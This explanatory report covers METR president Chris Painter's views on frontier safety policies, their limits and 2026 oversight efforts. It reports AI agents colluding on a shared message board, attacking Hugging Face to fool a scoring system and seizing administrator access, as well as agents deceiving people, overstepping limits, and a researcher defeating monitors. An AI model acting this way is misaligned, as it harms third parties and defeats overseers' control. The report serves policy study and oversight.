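# Chris Painter on Voluntary AI Safety Policies and Regulation

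## Who Chris Painter is and what a frontier safety policy contains

Chris Painter is the president of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities. Much of his work has been on frontier safety policies, documents in which an AI company states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for and what protections each one would require. METR proposed the idea in 2023, a number of companies voluntarily adopted it, and Painter and his colleagues have helped many of them draft their policies.

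### Painter's work at METR

Painter's early work was in machine learning for medicine and biotechnology. According to his METR staff biography, *Chris Painter*, he later held a fellowship in technology and national security at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the US Defense Department's office for bringing AI into the military. He ran METR's policy team before becoming its president. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk at an AI security conference, Painter (2025) said he was policy director and had led the team for about two years. He described the team's job as working out the purpose of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. One common answer was that the results should decide when a company has to tighten its security.

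As president, he deals with governments and AI companies, and he is trying to expand METR's third-party assessments, in which an outside body reviews a company's models or safety claims. He is also a part-time adjunct senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, according to CNAS's *Chris Painter*. On September 30, 2026, he testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing on attacks by AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed" from such systems.

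Most of METR's work is supplying that information. It says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents are on track to lose control of them. For years it mainly measured what agents could do, from small code edits to AI research. More recently it has also studied whether agents might act in ways no human intended, and whether anyone would notice and be able to stop them. It uses these methods in published assessments of companies and in investigations of incidents.

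METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It accepts significant free use of the companies' models, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. METR therefore depends on the companies for access, and it has advised some of the firms whose conduct it assesses. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, an article for the news site Axios, reported political attacks on some evaluators of this kind for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common.

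### The parts of a frontier safety policy

Companies use different names for these documents. The first was "responsible scaling policy" (RSP), which Anthropic still uses. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Painter says "frontier safety policy" to avoid favouring any one company's term. The core idea in all these documents is an if-then commitment: if a model shows a certain ability, the company will have a certain protection in place, or stop.

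METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) is the fullest guide to what companies have written in their policies. It compares twelve of them as they stood in December 2025 and quotes them at length. The extracts below from Anthropic's policy come from version 2.2, which the company replaced in February 2026. They are still a good illustration because that version spelled out every step.

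A frontier safety policy starts by identifying a dangerous ability and a plausible route from that ability to a catastrophe, which the field calls a threat model. The three most common threat models involve help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Painter's standard example is an AI system that could guide a novice through developing a biological weapon.

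Next, the company has to set a capability threshold, which Painter also calls a conditional red line, specifying how much help is too much and to whom. Anthropic set its threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use such a weapon. OpenAI's threshold also concerns novices, but the help has to be meaningful compared with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found that year does not cross it. Both definitions depend on words like "significantly" and "meaningful", so somebody has to judge whether a test result meets them.

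xAI went for a number instead. It accepts the risk of releasing a model if the model answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in a biology and chemistry test. That is easier to check, though it measures something else, namely how reliably the model refuses. It does not show how far the model could take a novice if the refusals failed.

The next part of a policy is the tests, which for the biology threshold can include sets of expert-written questions and uplift trials. Uplift trials measure how much a model helps novices with a relevant task. Anthropic ran such trials on its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A test can easily make a model look weaker than it is. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a weapons test until someone finds a way round the refusals, and a model without good tools will fail at tasks it could do with them. Anthropic therefore committed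 to testing versions without the safety training, and OpenAI uses versions that almost never refuse. METR calls this eliciting the model's full capabilities, and found a commitment to it in only seven of the twelve policies.

Companies also have to decide when to test again. Anthropic's rule called for a preliminary check and then a full assessment once a model was "notably more capable" than the last one fully assessed. One trigger was a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure of how much training has gone into a model. The other was six months' worth of improvements made after training.

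If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the policy requires protections against two ways of getting at the dangerous ability, which Painter calls the front door and the back door. The front door is the product itself. The company needs strong assurance that the model will refuse and that it can catch people who try to trick the model. Anthropic's standard at this level required red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to show that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to get seriously useful help with any consistency. The back door is theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and train the refusals away, so refusals in the product offer little protection without good security.

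Many companies have drawn on a report by RAND, a research institute, for their security tiers. RAND's third level is roughly enough to keep out hacking groups without state backing. The higher levels aim to keep out states, and Painter noted that people in the field disagree about whether a company can do that for long, or at all. He matched the lower levels to dangers such as a novice building a weapon, and security against states to more advanced abilities, such as automating AI research. Once a model could do that, it would be hard to say with any confidence what the next model could not do.

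The last part of the policy covers what happens if the protections are not ready. In Painter's summary, the company stops work on advancing capabilities until they are. Anthropic's version had several stages. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer could approve stopgaps that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking the model's answers on a whole subject. If no stopgap was good enough, the company would replace the model with a less capable one. If the failure lay in security, it would delete the weights. In the meantime, it would not train anything equally capable.

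Few policies go into that much detail, and they differ most on this point. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the choice between deleting weights and merely pausing development as an example of how far the commitments vary. METR counted nine policies with conditions for halting deployment and eight with conditions for halting development, while all twelve promised some kind of protection for models in use. The count of eight may be generous, since it includes NVIDIA on the basis of one sentence about "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which does not say when that would be. Microsoft, by contrast, says it will pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

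METR's original proposal also had an escape clause that let a company continue past its own threshold if it judged that the risk from AI in general was already intolerably high and that stopping would make matters worse. A company that did this had to tell the authorities and be open about the danger with its staff and the public. Painter said in 2025 that some published policies contain similar language, and that companies still needed to work out what it obliges them to do.

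### How the policies spread

METR developed the first version of the idea in early 2023, with advice from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and others. Anthropic published the first policy that September. METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered three policies.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, the UK and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies had agreed to them, and four more had joined by February 2025 (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The commitments are in effect a promise to write a frontier safety policy. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Each company agrees to assess the risks of its models, set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, and explain what it will do when a model reaches one. In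 the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Most existing policies came after this. In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies with published or announced policies, more than half of them from 2025. METR's December comparison also has twelve: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the same number in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

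That leaves eight of the twenty Seoul signatories. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The paper on China counts all eight as having failed to honour the commitment. That is a fair reading of what they signed, since neither IBM's summary nor Samsung's framework is a plan for managing severe risks from frontier models.

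### What "voluntary" means

Companies write their own frontier safety policies, or at least decide all of the wording. METR gives advice when asked and has published sample drafts, but it cannot approve or reject a policy, and it says that listing one in its index is not an endorsement.

The company also applies the policy to itself. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which includes "accepting any residual risks". Cohere's chief executive has delegated the decision to the chief scientist. Naver leaves it to the board or its risk management committee. In all three cases, the people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release work for the company that wants to release it or sit on its board.

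The same company can change the text. All twelve policies provide for updates, with good reason, because the tests and the threats change every few months. METR's *Published company policies*, a later edition of its index, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. But companies can also revise the thresholds and the halting conditions, so a company that is about to reach one of its own thresholds can change it without anyone's permission.

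The policies' remedies for a breach are mostly internal. OpenAI promises to investigate reported violations and to take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it finds one. Anthropic's version 2.2 gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches and promised an outside review about once a year, but the review was to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its published policy and complain in public, but the policy gives them no right to make the company comply. The Seoul commitments don't give them that right either. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists the commitments as never enacted.

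Campaigners for regulation see this as the main objection to the approach. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate that the companies' latest promises of transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". But California's SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

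## What Painter says voluntary policies achieve and where they stop

METR made the case for these policies in its September 2023 post *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, when it was still called ARC Evals. In the post's current text, METR calls RSPs a first step that worried companies could take by themselves and expects voluntary commitments to be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI".

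The opening contained neither point when the post first appeared. A copy on the Effective Altruism Forum, *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, preserves the earlier wording, in which METR called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and a "pragmatic middle ground" between people who wanted a moratorium and people who thought it was too early to worry. METR rewrote the passage a month later, after readers objected that it seemed to offer RSPs as a substitute for regulation. It also toned down its claim that adopting an RSP should be a reliable signal that a company would notice danger and react, saying instead that an RSP should "ideally" be a signal of how likely that was. Both versions describe RSPs as a testbed for later regulation.

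METR thanked Painter for help with the post's "framing and language", but we can't tell from this which of the post's views he shared. His own views are clearest in his February 2025 talk.

### What the policies achieve

Painter thinks much of the argument about AI policy is really about how soon transformative systems will arrive, and that such arguments rarely make progress. A frontier safety policy lets people who disagree about timing still agree on a plan. Sceptics have little reason to object, since the policy requires no intervention if the dangerous abilities never arrive, and if they do arrive, the company has already worked out its response.

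This only works if the tests catch the ability when it appears, a condition stated in METR's 2023 post. It also offers more to sceptics than to people who already think development should stop, because the policy lets a company continue until a test detects the ability.

The second benefit is that companies take safety and security more seriously. Without a policy, Painter said, executives tend to see model development as the "lifeblood" of the business, and safety and security as nice to have. With an if-then commitment, they can see that unfinished security work could hold up the next model. He said that "empirically" he had seen companies put more people and resources into security and safety as a result. The mechanism is plausible, and he was in a good position to see it, since METR advises many of these companies. But he named no company and gave no figures, and METR had proposed the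 policies. His claim also depends on what the companies would have done without a policy, which is hard for anyone to observe.

Painter also values the policies as a "pseudo-standard" that lets outsiders compare the safety plans of very different companies. Companies seem to make the same comparison. In his experience, companies with deep security expertise seldom ask why a policy calls for a particular measure and mostly want to know what other companies have committed to.

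### Where they stop

A published test result does little good if nobody competent checks it. Painter imagined companies publishing long, detailed evaluations that no outside expert reads, and he called for much more peer review. His example was his METR colleague Luca Righetti's critique of OpenAI's tests for biological weapons risk.

Painter said that companies' public statements easily blur two kinds of claim. In the first, a company has explored what its model can do and reports the results. In the second, it has given the model harder and harder tasks until the model began to fail, and concludes that the model's abilities stop there. Only the second supports an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. The safety case for the models of the time rested on that argument. Even with the second kind of claim, someone has to check that the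 failed tasks are a good proxy for the threshold.

He also expected inability arguments to become harder to make. METR's RE-Bench benchmark consists of AI research tasks meant to take people from the top labs a full eight-hour day. Models already did roughly as well on them as the human experts did in their first two hours. If models soon master harder tests that take months to build, failing a test won't reassure anyone for long.

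Painter suggested basing some thresholds on other evidence, such as how much a company uses AI in its own research or reports of incidents. For biological weapons, he pointed to uplift trials in real laboratories. Eventually, though, companies would have to admit that a model had the dangerous ability and show that they could control it. He worried that they would be slow to do this and would keep making half-hearted arguments that models lacked the ability when they in fact had it.

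The problem had grown by April 2026. In Odd Lots' *Understanding the Most Viral Chart in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a podcast interview with Painter and his colleague Joel Becker, Becker said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take people around twelve hours. The length of task that AI could complete at that success rate had been doubling roughly every four months, and METR was finding it harder to get people to do the longer tasks for comparison. Painter recalled that a few years earlier the best reason not to fear a rogue AI was that the systems "just can't do much". Once that stops being true, he said, people have to argue that they would catch the AI, or that it does not want to escape control. American Compass' *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, another podcast he recorded that year, also covers the difficulty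 of testing for alignment and sabotage.

This makes the lack of outside review more serious. An outsider with good access to a model can test what it can do. To judge whether a company can control the model, the outsider also needs to know how the company monitors it and whether the monitoring works. A voluntary policy lets the company decide how much of that to show.

The cost of security is also a problem, mainly for small companies. Painter said that a team of fewer than 30 people can be enough to reach the frontier of AI research. Someone had told him that meeting the security requirements might mean putting an entire team of 30 on security. That is one person's estimate, but a startup would understandably hesitate to sign up. Painter suggested making strong security cheaper, which he admitted was probably very difficult, rather than lowering the requirement.

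### Rivals and the escape clause

The last limit Painter described is competition. He said he had been hearing more questions about it since the rise of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. If a developer reaches its own threshold without the protections it promised, but models with the same dangerous ability are already widely available elsewhere, stopping might not reduce the danger and might even add to it. Asked how likely this was, Painter gave no number, but he thought it "quite likely" that developers would feel pressure to cross their thresholds because someone else had.

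METR wrote the escape clause for this situation. It lets a company continue past its own threshold. Under the 2023 version, the company first had to try every other way of preventing the risk, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It then had to admit that its scaling was "no longer safe" and keep working with governments on limits that would bind every developer, itself included. Painter suggested in 2025 that a company might also demonstrate the dangerous ability directly to officials.

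In *Responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards, listed the clause among the framework's three biggest failures and called it a "white knight clause that kills commitments." His objection is strong, because the company decides for itself whether stopping would be worse and has an obvious commercial interest in deciding that it would. Painter also left important terms undefined, such as what counts as advocating for state intervention.

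He defends the clause by arguing that companies will face this pressure with or without one, and that the worst outcome is for them to give in while "keeping up the pretense" that they have the risk under control. He would much rather they admitted it. If several companies said publicly that they were crossing thresholds they would have liked to keep, only because nobody else was bound, he thinks governments and the public might know how to solve the problem.

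That is why he welcomed a change in Google's framework that week. He warned that he might be misquoting it, but he recalled that Google would follow the framework if others did the same. Painter thought this condition was useful to take to governments, even though it can look like a company backing out of its promise, because the company has written down the rule it thinks everyone should follow and has said that its only difficulty is acting alone. A law that bound its rivals would remove that difficulty.

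The weakness is that a company gives up very little by saying this. Its willingness to be bound is tested only when a government proposes a binding rule.

The pressure can also come from a company's own finances. On Odd Lots, Painter worried about developers that borrow heavily to build data centres and then find evidence that they could lose control of their systems. Because of their debts, they might keep scaling when they would otherwise put more into safety. An agreement among rivals would not remove that pressure, and he doubted they would reach one, since the heads of the labs do not get along and each company can cite the others, or China, as a reason to keep going.

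### Whether the policies displace regulation or a pause

Painter hopes that governments will see the companies' predicament and step in. Critics in 2023 feared that the policies would instead convince governments that the companies had the situation under control. Campos argued that the name "responsible scaling" gave too favorable an impression, and that the framework let companies oversell weak commitments. He wanted the policies renamed "Voluntary Safety Commitments". He also wanted each one to open by stating that it "should not be implemented as public policies" and to point readers to rules that would be sufficient.

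Paul Christiano, who had helped METR develop the idea, replied in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He agreed that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, since some companies would not adopt them and those that did would lack proper oversight. But he expected them to make regulation easier by showing lawmakers what companies could already do and giving people practice in doing it. He said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made regulation harder.

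Christiano thought that a very good RSP might cut the risk tenfold, but he conceded that a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered hardware would cut it further. He saw little prospect of such a pause without much clearer evidence of danger, and he was less sure that a pause in the West alone would help.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on the company's RSP, went further in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and could ask companies to put that condition in their RSPs. He wanted companies to commit first and governments to then make the commitments mandatory, ideally in a stronger form. He thought governments were good at dealing with an industry in which most companies have accepted a standard and a few have not.

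A commenter who defended that year's open letter calling for a pause replied that the competitive pressure driving scaling also discourages a company from pausing alone and encourages one that does to resume early. The commenter wanted companies to have to show outside bodies that resuming development was safe, and those bodies to decide when it could happen. Painter's account of rivalry in 2025 supports the point about competitive pressure. Hubinger's plan addresses that pressure, but only once governments have acted.

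Nobody in this exchange had much evidence about how governments would react. Christiano said he was not an expert on policy and relied partly on conversations with people who knew more. He had mostly argued for RSPs where the likely alternative seemed to be less action. That is a fair defence of promoting them in those settings, but legislators might still later treat RSPs as enough, as critics feared.

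### Company policies as a draft for law

If governments step in, they have to decide how much to borrow from the companies' frameworks. At the 2025 talk, a UK government representative asked Painter what a company in an emergency could realistically ask the state to do. Painter had already mentioned legislation and emergency action without choosing between them. He answered that the public and the government should arrive at their own rules, and that they could "go harder on the companies than the companies would go on themselves". He did not want the existing frameworks to influence those rules too much, because they were what companies had been willing to accept voluntarily.

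This fits awkwardly with his praise for companies that publish the rules they would accept if everyone were bound by them. Those rules are useful to a government because they show what is feasible and what the industry has already conceded. But once they are published, anything stricter can look extreme. Painter did not explain how a government could use the companies' drafts without being anchored by them.

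In a 2023 post, METR expected tested policies, and the people who had carried them out, to be valuable to regulators. It also warned against simply copying the policies into law, since outsiders would probably want higher safety standards than companies had set for themselves. So a legislature could keep the basic sequence of threshold, test and protection, but set stricter thresholds and give the final decision to someone outside the company.

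Campos has a more basic objection, because he thinks the sequence itself leaves out a step. In ordinary risk management, an organisation first decides how much risk is acceptable, then shows that its own risk is below that level. He compared AI with nuclear power, where the US regulator requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical limit of one core-damage accident in 10,000 years. An RSP sets a level of ability and lists protections, but it doesn't specify how likely a catastrophe would still be with those protections in place. A law that used the same sequence would have the same gap, even with stricter thresholds. Campos argued that experts could estimate such probabilities for AI, as they had in the early days of nuclear safety, though he accepted that AI systems are much less well understood than reactors.

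A government can set any of these levels independently only if it knows for itself what the models can do. In April 2026, Painter said companies were still spending more time than the government on assessing frontier capabilities. He hoped that better-informed governments and a better-informed public would give society more time to work out a response, led by people who were not trying to control the technology themselves. Until governments catch up, they will find it hard to avoid the reliance on companies' own proposals that he warned the UK official about.

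## How the voluntary commitments have held up

Painter expected competition to push companies past their own thresholds, and wanted them to say so openly when that happened. An early test came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the rule that would have required it to stop.

### Anthropic's stop rule

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, if a model reached a threshold before the protections were ready, the company ultimately had to stop training models that capable. Version 3 dropped the promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. Anthropic now sets out the protections the whole industry would need to keep the risk low, and itself relies mostly on disclosure. It writes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models and asks outside reviewers to comment publicly on its reasoning.

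Holden Karnofsky, an early advocate of if-then commitments who now works at Anthropic, defended the change. He said the political will to slow AI down for safety had fallen well short of his hopes, and that he had always expected the first version to change a great deal. Supporters of RSPs had counted on governments to turn the policies into law, which would have bound Anthropic's rivals too. One supporter said in 2026 that this had become extremely unlikely, and that the new version therefore relied on transparency.

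Painter read a draft of Anthropic's new policy and told TIME that the change was understandable but was evidence that society is unprepared for the risks. This is consistent with what he said a year earlier, when he predicted the pressure that Anthropic later gave in to. Anthropic did so publicly and explained why. The new policy also resembles the Google condition he had welcomed, since it sets out what Anthropic thinks every company should do.

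However, this arrangement is weaker than METR's escape clause, which leaves the threshold in place and requires a company that crosses it to admit that its scaling is no longer safe. A company that rewrites the threshold beforehand can avoid that admission. Anthropic's Risk Reports could give the public much of the same information, although Anthropic writes them itself.

Critics complained less about the new policy than about how Anthropic had presented the old one. One recalled more than a dozen times when employees had said that the RSP tied the company to the mast. The employees had said that Anthropic might revise the policy as it learned more, but not that it would follow the policy only if other companies adopted something similar. Another critic said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who had promised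 what, and that his own writing on if-then commitments had generally discussed escape clauses. Both accounts may well be accurate, since someone deciding whether to work at Anthropic would have listened to its staff and would not necessarily have read Karnofsky's essays.

The critics also argue that if a company can change a commitment whenever it likes, the commitment only describes its current plans. This point is harder to answer. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar complaint in *Anthropic Risk Report* (August 2026). He accepted that companies must sometimes relax their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he wanted a much higher bar for changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it, and he wanted companies to honour thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count.

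Anthropic has since slowed down without a rule requiring it to stop. In September, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI had reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a run of incidents (Cotra, 2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A company may therefore slow down when it is worried enough, but it decides for itself how much worry is enough and when to speed up again.

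### The Frontier Risk Report

A disclosure policy depends on outsiders being able to check what the company discloses. METR made its most ambitious attempt at this in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI agents internally. METR published the resulting report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), that May.

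METR assessed whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that keeps running without human knowledge or permission. It looked at what the agents could do, whether they might try it, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. It concluded that they could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from a company that was actively looking for it. METR expected them to get substantially better at this within months.

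The assessment drew on 44 incidents of misbehaviour, according to URIBurner's data summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). Some came from public documents, some from METR's own tests, and others from companies that reported them to METR privately. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

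One METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic, testing the software that monitors its agents. Acting as a misbehaving AI, the researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, so the result is less serious than it sounds. Outsiders can't learn how well such monitors work from a published policy or by using the product.

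The companies had no right to approve the final public report, and METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could have left the project silently before agreeing to the release of its information, and they all could redact or anonymise anything not already public. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

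METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected the work. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though Painter counts easier comparison among the main benefits of frontier safety policies. METR stood by its conclusions, and leaving out a weak claim is often good editing, but readers can't tell which omissions were made to protect METR's relations with the companies.

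### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI brought METR in for a more urgent job that summer. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to communicate, and many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Painter told the Senate in September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. METR's written report puts the number launched in the tens of thousands, across several models, so Painter's figure of 10,000 may cover only part of the experiment.

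That report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of the investigators were METR staff, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, another research group. OpenAI had planned a two-day on-site visit. After they questioned how it had chosen the records it showed them, it invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much fuller set on the last visit. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and the contents of the message board, and they had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

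Wijk and colleagues significantly expanded and revised their report after the extra visits, which also corrected the public account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* explained that the agents could already work out the test answers and attacked mostly to learn how to fool the scoring system. People had assumed that the goal was to steal the answers. Platformer also pointed out that OpenAI did not have to make this level of detail public.

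OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered, from June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also shut off from its own researchers. They had to ask for data instead of retrieving it themselves.

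The investigation's most serious omission is that it did not cover what happened next. OpenAI says that agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters between July 13 and 19, but Platformer could say little about the aftermath beyond OpenAI's brief description.

The transcripts were also so long that the team relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and agents running the same model had taken part in the incident. The team found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

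OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, except the broad scope and terms of the work. The investigators said OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and said this had influenced their judgment during editing, but they stood by their findings. Investigators with a legal right of access would have much less reason to worry about whether companies would invite them again.

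### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a more permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators "such as METR" would have continuing access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept to its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the finished models and how the company trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

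Anthropic started with the consulting firm Accenture and paid for the work itself. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company said at the time that pooled or government funding would be better. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had also begun work. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic gave up any right to veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

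These terms are better than METR's previous ones. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August Risk Report, the company could have blocked publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) recorded in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it did not, and that it made no redactions. But they had worked only from the internal version of the Risk Report, so Anthropic had less to protect.

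Deeper access came with heavier redaction. In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable worry, particularly for a company that wants the whole industry to slow down. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for a judgment that METR itself called uncertain, because much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. METR did at least publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

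The access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the numbers behind it.

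### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the writer SE Gyges says METR cannot do the job Amodei described, mainly because of personal ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

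Curi also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials say such ties are normal in a small field, and that people who have worked at the leading companies are well suited to evaluating models. They have a point about expertise, but a well-qualified investigator can still have a conflict of interest.

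Gyges also objects to METR's finances. METR accepts free use of models from AI companies, which would otherwise cost a great deal. It also received $10 million through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR has committed to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its assessments. Its rules on donations are stricter than those of at least one other evaluator, Transluce. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of the group's 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and another 6% from OpenAI employees. METR's ban on donations from such employees would rule out that income. The ban does not address Gyges's complaint about the RAND money, because that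 complaint concerns investors.

METR has also been willing to contradict Anthropic in public. In May 2026, it reviewed the company's case that the risks from automating AI research were acceptable, and said Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). It found significant problems with the rigour of the argument, and thought the staff survey the company relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

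Gyges makes two practical objections. The first is that METR is too small to keep track of most of what Anthropic does. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The second is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. Gyges ranks this last among the objections, but it looks like the strongest, because METR would still need Anthropic's permission to come in even if it moved offices, turned down the free credits and hired more people. METR's admissions about its earlier work show that this need already affects its decisions at the margin.

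Better rules for evaluators might not help much with this. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for independent evaluations, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the standard cannot stop companies from using future access as leverage over evaluators.

Cotra has a different worry about the comparison with banking. She thinks it is premature to speak of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. Bank supervisors can apply established accounting rules, whereas METR's staff often have to design the test as well as run it, and a legal right of entry would not change that.

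### How far the evidence goes

These cases are a narrow sample. METR took part in all the outside reviews, and Painter, who runs it, has a stake in how people judge them. The four companies had also agreed to be examined, and companies in general may well be less open. A company that refuses an outside review leaves much less to write about, and if one had left METR's pilot partway through, the public might never have known it took part.

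The cases also do not show whether a company would obey its own stop rule if doing so would seriously harm its own interests. Anthropic changed its rule, which shows that the promise could not bind the company to its original terms, but not what Anthropic would have done if it had kept the rule and a model had triggered it. Painter's claim that the policies made companies invest more in safety has not been tested either.

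The evidence is better on outside review. Companies agreed to more of it in 2026 than before, and reviewers found important facts that the companies had not published. But each company reviewed had a large say in what outsiders saw or what the public could read. Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but "only based on their goodwill", which he did not think was enough.

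## How company policies have passed into law and what Painter asks of lawmakers

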